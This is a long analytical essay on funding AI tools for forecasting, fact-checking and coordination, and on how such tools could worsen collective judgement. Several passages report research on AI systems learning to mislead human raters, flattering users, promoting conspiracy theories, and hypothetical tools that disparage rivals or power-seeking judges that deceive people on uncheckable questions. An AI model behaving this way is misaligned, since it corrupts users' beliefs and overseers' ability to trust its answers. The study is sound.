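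The appendices describe three ways the gain might disappear. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may also drop their own projects in response to a donor's, so that the tool arrives no sooner than it would have anyway. And once AI can do most of the development, anyone may be able to copy the donor's work for almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob reply that companies may take a year or two to adjust, and the gain may matter most during that time. Donors can also choose tools that are less profitable, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. A good demonstration may even encourage companies to build similar tools.

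A short-lived gain is worth having if it changes the order of events. Suppose that in month 12 AI becomes able to help criminals carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and that a tool for assessing this danger arrives in month 14. For two months, the official has to approve or refuse new systems without it. If a donor brings the tool forward by three months, it arrives in month 11, a month before she needs it. The table shows how this could go wrong.

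| Illustrative case | Danger arrives | Tool is in use | Months of danger without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No donor | month 12 | month 14 | 2 |
| Donor brings the tool forward by three months | month 12 | month 11 | 0 |
| Companies then do less, which cancels two of the three months | month 12 | month 13 | 1 |
| The donor's work also brings the danger forward by two months | month 10 | month 11 | 1 |
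| Officials take four months to start using the tool | month 12 | month 15 | 3 |

In the last case the donor still does some good, because without the donor the same slow officials would have started using the tool in month 18, after six months of danger.

Real donors don't know these dates. Suppose they know only that the tool would otherwise arrive at some time between a year before the danger and a year after it, with every date equally likely. A three-month speed-up then reverses the order only if the tool would have been up to three months late, which has a chance of 3 in 24, or one in eight. If the tool would have been later than that, the speed-up still removes three months of danger. Averaged over all the possibilities, it removes

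(3 × 1.5 + 9 × 3) ÷ 24 ≈ 1.3 months

If the risk builds up month by month, the donor's three-month speed-up produces 1.3 safer months. If the disaster would happen as soon as the danger arrived, only the one-in-eight chance matters.

Donors could do better than this by backing tools that seem likely to arrive just too late. To identify them, donors would need good forecasts of AI progress, which people and AI systems have both been bad at making. The argument also applies better to a tool for assessing cyberattacks, which has an obvious deadline, than to one that traces quotations for voters, which doesn't. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob add that some tools need to arrive early because other systems depend on them.

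### Four levers

Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob name four ways to speed up an application.

The data lever means collecting examples that a model can learn from and designing tests that grade its work. For example, a team building a tool to help officials avoid serious mistakes might collect records of past ones. Good tests help most when a computer can run them automatically. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, improved by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob suggest that offering a prize for a better benchmark may sometimes do more than collecting the data directly.

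Of the levers, scaffolding is the most at risk of being made obsolete by the next generation of models. They accept this risk, but think scaffolding can be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data that stays useful. In their appendices, they favor curating high-quality datasets over improving scaffolding for one particular model, because many later models can learn from the same data.

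The strategy of directing more computing power to these tools depends on AI systems doing more of the research. A company that wanted better forecasting tools used to have to hire people and wait. If AI does the research, managers can instead give forecasting a larger share of the company's computing power. Persuading a few managers or government officials in advance could then achieve more than years of building the tools.

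The adoption lever covers obstacles that have little to do with AI. A tool might need a better interface, a trusted brand, or strong enough privacy protection that a ministry would let it read internal documents. Someone may also have to prepare the ministry to use it.

Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob concluded that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on such applications. They thought the right share could easily pass half once the applications became very important. They argue that this work lets a person steer far more thinking than direct technical research does, because AI systems will do most of the thinking, and that people can work on many applications in parallel, whereas in politics they compete for a few important positions.

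One reader thought the right share was closer to 5%. He expected companies to build most epistemic and coordination tools anyway, because politicians, executives and academics would all want to know which policies will be popular and which findings will hold up, and negotiating tools would be valuable in corporate mergers. He would concentrate on automating research into AI safety and governance, where companies have less reason to invest and people in the field can supply their own notes and drafts as training data. He thought even this would take little effort, since nearly everyone keeps old documents and organisations could share them when needed.

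Forethought's side replied that an eventual market doesn't settle the question, because the aim is to get the tools sooner. It argued that the most useful epistemic tools aren't obviously the most profitable, and that the reader's argument would count against his own choice, since any company ahead in the race has a strong interest in safety research. It also said he had overlooked other kinds of data, such as records of international negotiations or the working notes of people outside the field who are good at hard questions. The reader agreed that negotiators' notes would be very valuable. Neither side calculated its percentage, and both figures seem to be rough guesses at how much the market will leave undone.

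By 2026 the market had left much less for philanthropy to do in forecasting than in most other areas. Investors were backing forecasting start-ups, and traders were using AI forecasts to make money. There seems to have been no similar rush to build tools that trace claims to their sources or rate public figures on their records. Coefficient Giving had preferred forecasting to these tools, so if all that mattered was what the market would neglect, it was favouring the area that needed its money least. Forecasts for public decisions, such as forecasts of a safeguard's effect, are an exception because nobody can trade on them.

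### What becomes scarce when AI does the building

Forethought's argument changed once AI systems began to do much of the development. In a 2026 Forethought article, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden name three things that would limit progress once programmers' time mattered less.

AI systems that do research need computing power to think, run experiments and perhaps train specialised systems, so the richest organisations may build the best epistemic tools. A small nonprofit can't match their computing power. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want to persuade AI companies, governments and large donors to care about these tools before the technology is ready, and to help them judge which ones are worth building.

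Adoption and trust will also be scarce. People use tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so early tools may keep their position even when better ones appear. This is a danger if the early tools don't deserve that trust.

The third limit is the lack of ground truth. Coding agents are good partly because a computer can check whether a program works. Forecasts are also fairly easy to check. But it is hard to tell whether an explanation made an idea clearer or only left the reader feeling satisfied. Without such a check, a tool can become fairly useful by relying on the underlying model's general abilities, but making it excellent is much harder. People can supply the missing judgements, though their work becomes relatively more expensive as machines take over everything else. It also takes longer. If AI does a month's programming in an hour and an expert panel still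 needs a week to grade the results, grading takes nearly all the time.

These limits affect different tools differently. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think forecasting has few problems with ground truth, investors are probably already interested, and a good record will help win users. They would fund shared data for forecasting, and models trained only on text from before a certain date. For tools that judge misinformation, their main worry is trust. Responsible organisations tend to have more of the editorial judgement and expertise these tools now need, but automation would remove that advantage because anyone can buy computing power. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, the main problem is ground truth, and they suggest looking for training methods that give some reason to expect true answers.

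Some of this work can't wait for better AI. Recording how researchers discuss a problem over two years takes two years, even with better AI, and collecting people's judgements about which past decisions were wise also takes time that AI can't shorten. For a charity with little money, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building rival ones and gives large companies a reason to improve. Such evaluations are probably the best answer to the objection that the market will provide these tools without philanthropy. A company has no commercial reason to publish evidence that a competitor's forecaster is better than its own, and customers have some reason to doubt any evidence it does publish.

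### Who would use the tools?

Coefficient Giving says that people in finance and sport already rely on explicit forecasts, but officials in national security and public health often make major decisions by intuition. Finnveden guesses that human forecasting has spread slowly because putting probabilities on important questions and keeping score is useful, but not useful enough to let someone outperform professionals without having their experience. A ministry that ignores forecasting therefore doesn't fall visibly behind, and professions take a long time to change their habits.

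Rosenberg, of the Forecasting Research Institute, adds other reasons in his *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. Conditional forecasts are often the most useful kind for officials, but prediction markets have no good way of producing them. Markets also give traders an incentive to keep their reasoning private. Government reports rely on recognised experts, so they can't easily cite anonymous forecasters on a website.

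Another contributor to the debate thought forecasts took the wrong form for senior people, who don't think in exact percentages and so get little from a 63% chance on a narrow question. They keep a few possible futures in mind, along with the points at which they will have to choose. A forecast can influence them as part of those scenarios, and it becomes politically harder to ignore once colleagues have helped produce it.

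Abramovitch, in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, thinks that forecasting's supporters should begin with a problem and then look for the right tool, but instead ask how to turn forecasting into better decisions. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, set that question for an essay prize. One entry, *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, was by the executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The director, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, evidently agrees with Abramovitch that there is a failure to explain. Some demand may also never reach forecasters. A reader of Abramovitch's post asked whom the head of a charity outside AI should approach with a question.

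Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people are used to scoring AI systems and a ministry that ignores these systems will eventually fall visibly behind. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. Officials could also upload confidential documents for the system to consider, which he has heard is especially important to them.

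Lower costs won't remove every obstacle. A critic of Gooen's notes thought that AI forecasts would suit decisions that recur in much the same form, such as insurance claims, but doubted that they would suit political ones. In his example, a government has refused for two decades to sign an agreement with the United States, and a forecaster might put the chance of its signing within a year at 10%. A new ambassador then visits every member of parliament to ask for public support, and the government signs. The forecast was reasonable, but the useful contribution was the ambassador's plan, which nobody had thought to ask about. Gooen himself expected AI forecasts to become part of ordinary software, estimating sales, project costs and insurance risks. If so, the heaviest users may be companies' automated systems, which have little to do with preventing catastrophes.

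Some evidence suggests that officials want these tools, though most of it comes from people who supply forecasts. Rosenberg writes that senior decision-makers in American national security took an interest when the institute's benchmark showed AI catching up with the best human forecasters. The institute has also presented to the Congressional Budget Office, the American government's centre for AI standards, and the British science and technology department. A commenter on *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* pointed to examples of use by British ministers' teams and by officials in the United States. But officials' attendance at a presentation doesn't show that it changed a decision, and outsiders can't check the stronger claims. Two years earlier, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* found the forecasting platforms that the funder had supported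 "underwhelming" in their usefulness to important decision-makers, and doubted that private influence made up for it.

Companies show clearer demand, because some, like Mantic's customers, pay. AI companies have consulted the Forecasting Research Institute about biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them. Rosenberg finds people in AI unusually open to forecasts because they like numbers and face great uncertainty. One critic replied that the companies have poor safety policies or ignore them for profit, and would probably have behaved the same without the institute's advice.

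Prediction markets supply forecasts on a huge scale, but mostly on questions that people like to bet on. Abramovitch estimates that trading on them totals about $500 billion a year, with Kalshi and Polymarket each handling tens of billions of dollars a month. These figures are the total value of trades, so they are a poor measure of what anyone would pay for a forecast. Much of the trading is on basketball players' statistics or whether bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. Rosenberg thinks the markets' effect has been largely negative because they encourage gambling, though he says officials increasingly cite market prices and hopes that growing familiarity with probabilities will help more serious uses.

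Neither of these sources of money is available for the questions that matter most to the programme's supporters. The official can't trade on the effect of a safeguard, and she may not have a budget for advice on it. She also needs a conditional forecast, and AI systems were worse at those than at ordinary forecasts when the institute last tested them. A donor who wanted to help her would have to pay for better conditional forecasts and for someone to fit them into her office's work.

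Supporters of forecasting disagree about when to begin that second task. Finnveden eventually wants governments to use AI forecasting, but he suspects, without much confidence, that developers should first improve their tools elsewhere, because working with governments is slow. In a 2026 article, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden favour getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if the tools aren't yet very good, so that people become familiar with them and developers learn what goes wrong. Another contributor to the funding debate compared forecasting to seatbelts and childproof medicine caps, which worked well long before most people used them. The comparison supports spending on adoption, but many governments eventually made seatbelts compulsory, and ministers are unlikely to be required to consult forecasts.

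## Could the tools make collective judgment worse?

A reasoning tool works by changing what its users believe, so if the tool is wrong, wider use spreads the error. If every ministry consults the same bad AI forecaster, they may all make the same mistake at once, and no minister will have a colleague with a different estimate to check against.

In their 2026 Forethought article on automated development, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in the two biggest risks of rapid progress in their field.

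### When nobody can check the answer

Epistemic misalignment occurs when powerful tools steer beliefs away from the truth without anyone noticing. It can happen without bad intentions. Developers need some signal of quality to improve a tool, and when nobody can check the answers, the obvious signal is whether people find them helpful. People may like an explanation because it is right, or because it is fluent, confident and close to what they already thought, and training reinforces whatever earns the rating. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, so the danger grows as developers try harder to improve the tool.

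Suppose a parliament is deciding whether AI systems deserve legal protection and asks an AI system whether digital minds are conscious. The developers trained that system by showing readers pairs of explanations and asking which was clearer. In one pair, the first explanation describes what several theories of consciousness imply and concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The second argues that consciousness needs a living body, points out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, and concludes that no software can suffer. If 70% of readers choose the second, the system will learn to give answers like it. But the readers' choice depends on their tastes and would be the same even if AI systems were suffering. Readers who were fond of their AI companions might have chosen an equally neat argument for the opposite conclusion.

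No later event would correct the parliament, because a law based on a bad theory of consciousness produces no visible failure like a bridge collapse. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden point out that people could hand the universe to digital minds that feel nothing, or deny dignity to ones that do. Very long-range forecasts have the same problem, because their outcomes will be known far too late for anyone to train on them.

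Researchers have observed this mechanism on questions that have right answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

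*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding for personal advice, from two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system. Those who got a flattering system became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more, were more willing to use it again and rated its answers as better, so a developer who trained on those ratings would make the advice worse.

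Neither experiment shows that tools already mislead people about philosophy. No experiment could show that directly, because philosophy has no established set of correct answers to check against.

Using AI systems as judges can also pass errors from one generation to the next. If the first judge has subtle faults, the system it trains will have them too, and that system may become the next judge. Suppose that 5% of the first judge's verdicts are wrong. If each generation multiplies the error rate by 0.8, it falls to about 0.5% after ten generations. If each multiplies it by 1.2, it rises to about 31%. Without ground truth, the developers couldn't easily tell which was happening. If some of the systems also sought power, they could deliberately mislead people on exactly the questions that people couldn't check.

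### Does philosophy have to be solved first?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has raised this worry for many years. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that people may be unable to defend themselves against AI manipulation until they solve metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning good and how anyone can tell. To do so, they would need to know which arguments ought to persuade them. He thinks solving metaphilosophy could take several decades, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Deciding how to treat AI systems may likewise depend on understanding consciousness. He therefore thinks it likely that at least one of these problems has no acceptable solution without a long pause in AI development.

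His argument applies to AI for epistemics. He worries that a movement to solve such problems will attract people whose income and status depend on having a solution. They would tend to be overconfident, which would make it harder to build support for a pause. The funding record doesn't prove him right, but people running a programme that promises to improve judgement in time have an obvious interest in believing that there is enough time.

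One of Dai's readers objected that even a pause of decades might not be enough to solve some of these problems, since people have already worked on them for centuries. Another said that society may need only one particular kind of progress by a certain deadline, rather than a solution to a whole field. In the example, the parliament might not need a theory of consciousness if it could find a policy that would be tolerable under all the leading theories.

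In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a sceptic doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy and thought that people make progress by testing their ideas against the world, for example by building institutions. Wei Dai, who wrote the post, accepted that this might be right and wished that more people would study the possibility. Another participant thought that a good answer is, roughly, one that still seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. A third suggested that anyone who understands the world will understand how philosophy proceeds. Dai answered that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy, and he wanted a theory of ideal reasoning in order to build AI that does better. Reflection may also be an unsafe standard. When Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety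 mechanisms, a reader answered that reflection is the dangerous part, because it can lead someone to conclude that a golden age requires killing a class of people, and that gut feeling is what stops him.

The most optimistic reply comes from Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if it can't, he thinks the systems will probably get closer than people do. He argues that people came to know some philosophy as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution never selected for philosophical skill, and that developers can aim for that skill directly.

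He describes two plans. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people usually being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. It fails if that stops being true at some level, or if equally skilful reasoners can reach incompatible views. On a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Another danger discussed in the episode was that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Graders in a slave-owning society, for instance, would probably have marked down a system that argued for abolition.

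The second plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuition and simplicity. They would see which did best on questions whose answers can be checked, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its views on other questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best method for science may be to find simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, in which case success in science wouldn't show which systems have them.

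He would trust the systems most where different methods agree, but how much agreement should count depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose three systems each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they are all right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 93% of the time. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same text, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, no more often than one system alone. Most large models learn from overlapping text, so 70% may be the more realistic figure.

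### Lasting trust in the wrong tool

Trust lock-in is Forethought's term for lasting reliance on a tool that doesn't deserve it. Forethought warns that someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral but serves the agenda. More probably, a mediocre tool could win users before better ones exist, then keep them by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals, because that is good for business. If an official asked it which forecasting tool her department should buy, she would get a biased answer that could keep her from switching to a better one.

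Users may not discover the problem by themselves. Suppose one fact-checker is right 80% of the time and a rival 90%. A user would have to ask both about 100 checkable questions to see the difference clearly, at two standard errors. At one question a week, that takes nearly two years, and few people would do it. On questions nobody can check, users can't compare the two at all.

Some groups already protect a false belief by treating criticism of it as evidence for it. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives the example of Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy. A tool trained to keep its users could learn to present unfavourable reviews the same way. There is no direct evidence yet that an epistemic tool has locked in undeserved trust. The usual defence is that people learn from experience, which works well where results are public.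 Forecasting tournaments, for example, rank contestants afresh every season, so a forecaster that declines soon loses its place.

Even an accurate AI forecaster can cause trouble if people trust it too much. If everyone believes a system that gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect this to become serious only when people trust AI forecasters very highly, which leaves time to prepare.

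### An advantage for whoever has the best tools

Someone who understands events better than her rivals can earn more money or win more political fights, and then use the gains to get better tools. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration. If two investors start with the same amount of money, and one's tools earn 10% a year while the other's earn 5%, the first will have about two and a half times as much as the second after 20 years. The advantage would grow faster if the leader could keep buying better tools than anyone else.

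Forethought considers two ways this could end. In one, companies and countries with plenty of computing power flood the public with distracting or misleading material, and their own AI systems learn from it, so that even the manipulators can no longer tell what is true. In the other, they keep excellent tools for themselves and leave everyone else confused indefinitely. Forethought isn't sure which is more likely or more worrying.

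Giving rivals access at the same time, as Finnveden favours, would narrow the gap. So could cheap AI, by giving something like a research staff to people who could never afford one. But access alone doesn't let people check what a rival claims to have found. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden notes that an organisation able to develop its own AI can verify some claims by repeating a developer's main experiments, or even its whole training run. Everyone else has to rely on track records and endorsements. An opposition party that subscribes to the same forecaster as the government can read its forecasts but can't check for itself whether someone has tampered with them.

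### What happens to people's own reasoning

People who let AI systems do their thinking may get worse at it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version designed to give hints but not answers, and some without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those using the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, and those using the tutoring version did 127% better. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this loss.

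Adults learning a professional skill showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished slightly sooner, but that difference in time could have been due to chance.

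Both experiments measured what people could do once the AI was gone, but a minister will usually still have her tool, so it also matters how well she decides with it. The evidence on that is more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave some of 991 participants an AI assistant to consult while they made forecasts. It improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with people who had a much weaker model. One of the two assistants was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and people who used it still improved. This suggests that even a flawed assistant can help, but this one wasn't designed to mislead its users, so the result is little evidence about one that was.

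A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and an alert user catches 60% of its errors. The final error rate is 5% × 0.4 = 2%. If years of reliance reduce the share she catches to 20%, the rate rises to 4%. That is still lower than the 6% she would get if she stayed alert but used a tool that was right only 85% of the time. Losing some skill can therefore be worth it for a better tool when errors are scattered and each does little harm. It is not worth it for the official approving AI systems, because a single missed error could be catastrophic, and a hostile system would choose to make the errors she misses.

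Forethought also describes a slower effect. Until now, people and groups with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose influence. If AI systems made all the decisions that power depends on, a leader could believe almost anything and keep her position. Finnveden doesn't know how much this pressure has mattered, but finds it hard to rule out that it has been important.

### Assistants that keep out unwelcome truths

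People will probably need AI assistants to filter what reaches them, because much of it will come from other AI systems trying to persuade them. But as Finnveden warned, people may use these filters to shut out views they now find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and so lose the ability to ever change their minds. Communities might also pressure their members to adopt such filters. In the voter's case, an assistant told to hide attacks on the mayor might hide the police note that explains the burglary figures, because the note first appeared in a hostile newspaper.

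People in today's filter bubbles still meet colleagues and relatives who disagree with them. Forethought imagines bubbles complete enough that this rarely happens. Filters could also harm institutions that haven't adopted them. If a ministry's staff all live in similar bubbles, the ministry will have a distorted picture of the world even if its own software is sound.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the system that agreed with them, which suggests that people would be happy with such assistants. An assistant could instead present the best case for a view its user rejects, or look for contradictions among her beliefs. Finnveden's list includes both ideas. But someone who wants protection won't choose that assistant, and a law that forced it on her would give the state a say in what she reads.

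A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that motivation may matter more than tools. People who feel threatened look for allies and repeat what their side says to show loyalty. Fake material can do damage even if nobody believes it, because people conclude, correctly, that it is hard to tell what is true, and then they stop trying.

### Coordination tools in the wrong hands

Tools that help rival governments trust each other could also help a few conspirators trust each other. This is one way the seizure of power that Forethought warned about could happen. Coup plotters have always had to worry that one of them would talk. If ten plotters each have a 5% chance of betraying the plan, it stays secret about 60% of the time. They might accept AI monitoring because it binds them all, and if it cut each plotter's chance of betrayal to 1%, the plan would stay secret about 90% of the time. AI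 systems could also do the work of some helpers who might have refused.

Commitment tools carry a different risk. Suppose a state could hand control of a cyberattack to an AI system, which would launch it automatically unless a neighbour gave up some territory. The neighbour would have to take the threat seriously, because nobody could call off the attack. Each state would then want to threaten first, which is the race to extort that Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob fear. If both commit at about the same time, their systems may launch attacks that neither state wanted.

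Even an agreement that everyone welcomes could do harm if people couldn't undo it. For example, if a treaty on digital minds were signed next year and AI systems enforced it permanently, it would preserve whatever the signatories happened to believe about consciousness.

These arguments are theoretical, and no experiment has measured how much coordination tools help conspirators compared with governments. Many of the defences are legal, such as requiring states to publish their commitments and set expiry dates for them. Conspirators would ignore those rules, so the main protection against them is probably limiting who can run strong AI systems without oversight. But that conflicts with the wide access that would prevent concentration of epistemic power.

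### Safeguards and their gaps

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden propose several safeguards, and each helps with only some of the harms.

| Safeguard | What it does best | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open and auditable systems | Expose hidden agendas and self-promotion | Errors on questions nobody can answer, loss of skill, filters that users choose |
| Independent evaluation | Lets buyers compare tools before one becomes entrenched | Errors the evaluators share, unequal access, misuse of coordination tools |
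| Developers without a stake | Removes the motive to flatter or mislead | Honest mistakes, richer rivals with worse motives |
| Data gathered early | Gives developers something better than popularity to train on | Deliberate misuse, dependence, undeserved trust |

When people disagree about whether to trust an auditable system, outsiders can inspect its records. X's public ratings, for example, revealed the political gap in how people judged AI-written notes, but not whether the notes or the raters were biased. Openness is also hard for large models, because their training data is valuable and far too big for anyone to read. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that a developer could train a model on a short set of written principles and publish those instead of the data. He adds that outsiders may not believe what a company says about its methods unless whistleblowers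 are protected and auditors can check.

Independent evaluators can run the truthfulness tests, quizzes and comparisons between audiences that Finnveden proposed. Their reports are most useful before a tool becomes the standard. On the digital-minds question, though, evaluators would have to rely on their own judgement of what makes a good explanation, and they may be as easily won over by an appealing explanation as the readers who trained the system.

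Forethought would prefer the tools to come from developers whose incentives match the public interest, because a builder makes thousands of small decisions that outsiders never see. Such developers rarely have the most computing power, so evaluating other people's tools may suit them better than building their own.

Early data can include training processes as well as records of wise decisions. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are interested in self-play, in which copies of a system improve by competing or arguing with each other. If researchers found a version that gave good reason to expect true answers, later developers could scale it up with more computing power. The two think a system might become able to learn from such a process before it was clever enough to invent one. But it is hard to know whether winning an argument in self-play is related to being right. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden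 say they don't have a clear picture of how to prevent epistemic misalignment, and ask for more work on it soon.

Finnveden has also suggested laws against harmful persuasion, such as requiring sources for every claim in live AI content that a political campaign pays for. He thinks it would plausibly be good if that made campaign chatbots dull. The law wouldn't reach a foreign government, and a campaign could mislead people with well-sourced but one-sided facts.

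### Do the methods help honest users more?

The case for building these tools depends partly on whether they help readers more than propagandists. In 2024, the evidence on persuasion looked reassuring. In the "web of lies" test from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), a model talked to people about a factual question and tried to persuade them of either the right or the wrong answer. Models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than false ones in this early test, which Finnveden cited in his August 2024 essay for Forethought.

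That advantage has since become doubtful. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while either a person paid for success or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The model was more persuasive in both directions, so it raised scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

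*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compares AI's ability to increase and reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to argue for or against it. A version without safety restrictions increased belief as effectively as it reduced it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People also rated the system that promoted conspiracies more favourably, and trusted AI more afterwards. However, a corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

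Truth may therefore have an advantage only when somebody requires the system to be accurate. A propagandist has no reason to do that, and training for persuasion seems to reduce accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompts by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A newer preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that a dishonest user could gain a lot, though raising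 money for a charity is different from convincing people of something false.

Research on defending against manipulation can also help propagandists. In his January 2024 list, Finnveden favours a method from the researcher Tom Davidson, which would train AI systems to spot arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. A browser could warn readers about such arguments. But a propagandist could use those arguments as a guide to what works for false claims, or keep rewriting a leaflet until the detector stopped flagging it. The propagandist also has the easier task, because he can count how many people changed their minds, while the defender has to tell manipulation from a good argument that happens to be moving.

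Other tools seem to favour the defender by design. Forethought argues that provenance is hard to fake, so if readers routinely traced claims to their sources, politicians might switch to subtler language but the public would still be much better off. Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't explored this question deeply. The argument is stronger for tracing than for highlighting rhetoric, because a false chain of sources has to hold up when readers check each link, whereas writers can always find new forms of loaded language.

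Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue that building nothing isn't safer, because some tool will be the first that people trust, and if everyone who worries about lock-in stays away, someone who doesn't worry will build it. The argument is convincing for forecasting and for fact-checking by chatbots, where companies are already competing. It is weaker where there is no rush to build, as with tools that rate public figures on their records, because a careful team could create demand that a careless one later meets. It also doesn't justify publishing every method, since a team can release a provenance tool without releasing its research on which arguments persuade people. Dai's objection still applies to philosophy, where a careful builder may be no better than a careless one at knowing whether the tool is right.
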